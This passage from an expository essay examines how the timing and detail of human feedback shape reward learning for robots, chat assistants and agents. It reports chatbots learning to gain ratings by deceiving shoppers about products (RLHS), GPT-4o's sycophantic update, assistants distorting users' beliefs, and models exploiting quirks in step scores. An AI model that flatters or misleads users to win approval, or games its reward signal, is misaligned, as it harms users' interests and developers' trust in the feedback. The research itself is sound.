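Clip length is another compromise between what suits the rater and what suits the program. The researchers found 50 steps of hopping too short to judge, but they avoided much longer clips because longer clips usually make reward learning harder.

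### Asking the same people in different ways

Measuring the effect of timing would require the same people to judge the same behaviour at the same level of detail, both live and afterwards. *REACT* (2024) comes fairly close. People played six games of Space Invaders with a robot teammate. They pressed keys during the games to give it feedback, and answered survey questions after every second game.

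| Games | How often the robot came over to help |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Never |
| 3 and 4 | Three times |
| 5 and 6 | Once, at the end |

This design could help to reveal an end effect if the surveys asked for an overall verdict. Researchers could then check whether the single late visit improved that verdict more than the key presses would predict. But a key press responds to a moment and the survey covers two games, so the two kinds of feedback differ in how much play they cover as well as in when they are given.

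In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters reviewed five-minute episodes and clicked on a timeline wherever the agent had done something good or bad. They might mark the moment when it picked up the object it had to move. These marks help with credit assignment much more than a single score does, without requiring a rating for every step. Raters made about 14 marks per episode, or one every 21 seconds, and more than five million in total. Most episodes had only one rater, so there is little evidence of how well people agree about which moments are important.

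*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) collected both comparisons and demonstrations from the same people, but demonstrations are not evaluative feedback. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) varied the level of detail more cleanly by having one language model label either the steps or the outcome of the same solutions, but a model's labels can't show how people's judgments change.

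None of these studies separates timing from grain in human feedback, and one that does is hard to find. To compare the two, the laundry robot's owner could rate each fold live, rate the same folds from a recording a day later, and then score the whole job. The researchers would have to correct her live ratings for lag. They should also time her answers to see how much work each method takes, and have other people rate the same recording to see how much raters agree. Some owners would have to watch without rating the first time, since live rating can change a later verdict, as it did in Ariely's vice experiment.

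## Chat assistants rated by message, by step and after the outcome is known

The laundry robot's owner can see at once whether a shirt is badly folded, but someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy may think bad advice is excellent until the television arrives. Waiting can therefore improve a person's judgment, even if they forget some of the conversation.

A person's early and late ratings of the same chat can disagree for at least three reasons, and each needs its own test.

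| Cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | She has forgotten the useless replies in the middle | Let her reread the chat before she rates it |
| New information | The television turns out to have the wrong screen | Tell her the outcome and ask again straight away |
| Changed standards | After a week of good answers, she expects more | Have her rate an old, unchanged answer again |

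### Advice that sounds good

Companies often train chat assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of answers provide the reward. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that people who judge a conversation as soon as it ends are partly predicting how the advice will turn out. A TAMER trainer who rewards a promising checkers move is also making a prediction, but a chatbot, unlike the checkers program, can persuade the person rating it to expect a good outcome.

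In the main test, a shopper chooses one of three products or buys nothing. She needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, but only the chatbot has the data on which products have it. Her true utility is −1 if she buys a product without the feature and 0 if she buys nothing. If she buys a suitable product, her utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so it is at most 1.

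Liang and colleagues distinguish the value a person expects from the value an independent simulator expects. In simplified form:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}[U(s)]$$

Here, s is the state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K, and U is the resulting utility. The shopper's belief after the chat is b, and P_W is the belief of a simulator that has not seen the chat.

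Suppose the chatbot falsely says that the cheapest television has 8K, and the shopper is now 90 percent sure that it does. She expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it, so she is pleased with the advice. A simulator that puts the chance of 8K at 10 percent predicts −0.8, and even a poor one that puts it at 30 percent predicts −0.4. The simulator can be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by lying to the shopper, because the lie doesn't change the simulated outcome. The chatbot could still learn to exploit a regular error, for instance by recommending a brand the simulator overrates.

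Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) adds a step before the feedback. After the shopper decides, a language model simulates what happens next. For example, she might discover that the television lacks 8K. The judge sees this outcome before saying which of two chatbots gave better service.

For training, Liang and colleagues used a language model instead of people as both shopper and judge. One chatbot trained on immediate feedback received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its shoppers' average true utility was −0.71, which means at least 71 percent of them bought something unsuitable. When the feedback came after simulated outcomes instead, average utility rose to 0.18. It was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, smaller model simulated the outcomes.

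To check the artificial judge, the researchers had 30 people evaluate each of ten training scenarios. The majority agreed with the judge on all ten. This is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 80 percent of the time would still have about one chance in nine of matching it on all ten.

### What 200 shoppers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each one of ten shopping scenarios. In every scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with RLHS. Participants could ask about the feature they needed or the price, and the chatbot gave answers the researchers had generated beforehand.

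Everyone rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone then rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
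| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the first rating would have thought the two chatbots equally good. New information is the obvious explanation for why their second ratings differed. Memory can hardly explain it, since half the participants finished the whole study in under five minutes. The difference also can't be due to how much of the conversation each rating covered, because both covered all of it. Being asked twice did not by itself lower people's ratings, since those of the RLHS group stayed the same. However, the second question also asked people to consider their long-term satisfaction, which may have changed what they thought they were rating.

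The first rating correlated significantly with true utility among people who used the RLHS chatbot, but not among those who used the other chatbot. How reliable an immediate rating is therefore seems to depend on whether the assistant has learned to exploit it.

The study suited judging in hindsight because the outcome was quick and clear. Shoppers spent no money of their own, and they saw on the screen whether they had bought the right thing. By contrast, someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may wait years for an outcome and never learn how much the advice contributed.

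Hindsight also shows people only the results of the choice they made. Liang and colleagues describe a failure in which a shopper needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The RLHS chatbot recommends one for $950 as the only suitable model, without mentioning another for $770. The shopper gets her adjustable racks and sees no reason to complain, although her true utility is only 0.81. To notice the problem, she would have to learn about the dishwashers she did not buy. The researchers call this information oracle hindsight, and it also worked in their simulations.

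A simulation also has to stop somewhere. If it covers N steps after the conversation, the error it makes in comparing two assistants is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor and the rewards lie between r_min and r_max. After 50 steps, with a γ of 0.9, this is about 0.5 percent of the largest possible difference in total reward. With a γ of 0.99 it is 60 percent. A short simulation is therefore enough for a purchase that soon proves right or wrong, but not for advice whose effects build up slowly.

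### Thumbs-up during use

Approval can mislead developers of deployed products, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On April 25 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

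The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the problem. This is the company's early assessment, not the result of an experiment. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, outsiders can't tell from this account how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

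Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The experts had no hindsight either, yet they noticed something the users' ratings missed, so part of the problem was whose judgment counted and what those people were looking for. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

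In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar problem in conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They used AI classifiers to find conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgments for her or take over personal decisions. For example, it might write every message she sends to her boyfriend. Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

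To see whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues drew on more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average. The picture changed when there were signs that harm had actually happened:

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up |
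|---|---|
| Potential for any of the three problems | Above average |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had acted on advice or judgments that were not true to her values | Well below average |

Some users sent a message the assistant had written and later came back to say "it wasn't me". They knew how things had turned out and gave lower ratings. Most users who had come to believe a conspiracy theory, however, showed no regret. Asking them later would not have helped, because they had not learned that they were wrong.

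However, the low ratings are less informative than they look. The classifiers often recognised harmful actions by the user's regret, so they partly selected for unhappy users. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less disempowering answer.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people considered hypothetical conflicts and received either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. Those who received the sycophantic reply rated its quality 0.63 points higher and their likelihood of returning 0.82 points higher. They were also 2.08 points more convinced that they had been right and 1.34 points less willing to repair the relationship. Asking for ratings later would correct the higher scores only if people had come to see the conflict differently by then.

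Training on human preferences does not always reproduce the bias in raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as usual.

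### One reply or the whole conversation

Outcomes aside, a user's ratings of single replies may not add up to her rating of the whole conversation. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) collected both kinds of rating from the same people. For the study, 109 employees of a technology company had 695 conversations with chatbots about their own work and personal problems. After each conversation ended, they rated the empathy of every reply and then of the conversation as a whole, from 1 to 5. The study therefore doesn't test whether rating replies during the conversation would give different results.

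Conversations with at least one poor reply received overall ratings 0.66 points lower, after adjusting for the chatbot, the user and the topic. That seems like a lot for one reply. On average, users considered empathy relevant in between four and five replies per conversation. If four replies are rated 4 and a fifth is rated 2, the mean is only 0.4 points lower than if all five were rated 4.

This might mean that people give extra weight to the worst moment, as the peak-end rule predicts. But some of these conversations had several poor replies, and their other replies may have been weaker too. A better test would compare each conversation's overall rating with the average rating of its replies. Rating every reply first may also have pulled the overall rating towards that average, as continuous rating did in Ariely's vice experiment. If so, a poor reply could have a larger effect in ordinary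 use.

*SENSE-7* can't show whether users had forgotten anything, because they went back over every reply. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) offers some evidence about memory. Annotators' average rating of single turns matched outside raters' scores for the whole dialogue reasonably well, but not participants' scores. The paper attributes this to outside raters being able to reread the dialogue, whereas participants had only heard it and might forget parts. Later turns also had more effect on the overall score.

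Forgetting is a plausible explanation, but participants also know things that outsiders don't. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) likewise found that outside raters agreed with users more about single turns than about whole sessions. Users who rated much lower than the outside raters most often complained that answers were too short to be useful. Two said the agent replied too slowly, which someone reading the transcript would not experience. Having participants reread their transcripts before rating would separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of this knowledge.

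Averaging the scores of individual exchanges can work well when the rater doesn't rely on human memory. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a language model scored each exchange in mental health conversations, and the averages closely tracked the scores for full conversations. But an average can hide the reply that a developer needs to fix. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) argues that whole-conversation scores dilute the few turns that decide whether a user is satisfied, and collects ratings of single turns from the original users instead.

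Single replies can also be hard to rate consistently. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated 492 chatbot replies to simulated users in a suicide or self-harm crisis, judging how safe each reply was and whether it was fit to send. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send, and Rein and colleagues discarded the ratings. When the same clinicians checked the final reply of each conversation against specific criteria, such as whether it named a crisis service, kappa was 0.64.

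Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two clinicians each call 95 percent of replies safe. They would agree on 90.5 percent by chance, so if they agree on 91 percent, kappa is only 0.05. Kappa can therefore be low even when raters agree on most replies, as Rein and colleagues point out for some of their other ratings. Even so, the contrast suggests that asking a precise question matters at least as much as rating a small piece of text. Raters can agree more easily on whether a reply names a crisis service than on whether it is safe.

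### Has the assistant changed, or the user?

Ratings often rise or fall during a conversation. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 after the fifteenth. Users may have become stricter, but the assistant also used its tools less, in 26 percent of late turns compared with 70 percent of turns in the middle of conversations. People whose conversations last more than 15 turns may also have harder problems.

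*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) compares ratings of replies written by people and by a language model. Averaged over both, ratings rose as the dialogues went on, but the trend was less favourable for the model's replies. If raters had simply become more generous, both kinds of reply should have gained equally, so the difference suggests that the model's replies got worse relative to the human ones.

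People's standards may also change over days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an assistant about relationships once a day for five days. Only some of the assistants used personal information about the user. People's views of the assistant's competence, usefulness and closeness to them changed over the five days, mainly because of repeated use rather than personalisation. Their standards may have changed, but they had also seen more of what the assistant could do, and the topic changed each day. Asking them to rate the first day's transcript again on the last day would help separate these explanations.

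### Marking each step of a finished answer

When an assistant solves a mathematics problem, a rater can mark each step of the solution as right or wrong. A process reward model is trained to predict these marks, while an outcome reward model is trained to predict only whether the whole solution succeeded. Step labels are fine-grained but still retrospective, because the rater starts after the solution is finished.

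Suppose three shirts cost $12 each and a voucher takes $6 off the total. A model writes that 3 × 12 = 38 and that 38 − 6 = 30. The mistakes cancel out, so the answer of $30 is correct. A check of the final answer alone would reward this solution, but a rater labeling each step would catch both errors.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* compared reward models trained on step labels with reward models trained on outcome labels, using a large model to supply both kinds of label. The models trained on step labels did better, whether they had one solution per problem or 200. Outcome labels from the large model also worked noticeably better than checking the final answer, as one would expect if some correct answers come from bad reasoning.

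That was in 2023, and developers can now get some of the benefit without people marking steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human step labels as reliable but expensive. In its method, a model writes out its reasoning about a solution, then predicts whether the solution is correct, and is rewarded only for the prediction. The model is more likely to predict correctly when it notices a bad step, so it gets better at checking steps without seeing any step labels.

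*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly to maximise learned step scores can exploit quirks in the scoring without reasoning any better, much as a chatbot can exploit a shopper's optimism.

Step labels also require knowing whether a step is right, which is fairly easy in arithmetic. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when an agent browses websites or edits files, the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. A label for one action can therefore be as fine-grained as a thumbs-up and still require hindsight.

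### Finding the mistake in a long agent run

In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 22 computer science students to find the decisive mistake in failed runs by AI agents. The runs averaged 156 steps. In one, an agent planning a trip mistook the price of one night's lodging for the price of two. Later checks corrected a different error in the budget but left this one in place.

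The students had to find the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. Nobody watching live could have identified this error with certainty, because the agent might still have corrected it ten steps later. In half the runs, the error came at least 48 steps before the end.

Even with the full record and the result in front of them, people often disagreed. Zhang and colleagues compared 310 pairs of independent judgments.

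| How close two people's answers were | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% |
| Within five steps | 50.3% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 38.1% |

The students agreed more often, in 66.1 percent of pairs, about which part of the system was responsible. Forgetting is unlikely to be the main problem, since they could search the record and had factual summaries to help them navigate it. They had to decide which of several linked errors caused the failure, and knowing the outcome isn't enough to decide that.

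Published studies usually give the length of agent runs in steps rather than time, so there is little direct evidence about how well people judge runs that last for hours. But reviewing even moderately long runs takes a lot of time. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators checked errors that a language model had already flagged, and needed about 20 minutes per run for customer-service tasks and 30 for data analysis. *OSReward* (2026) reports that labelling its collection of computer-use runs as successes or failures took roughly 800 human hours, including three judgments per run and later reviews. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 runs would take one reviewer 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.
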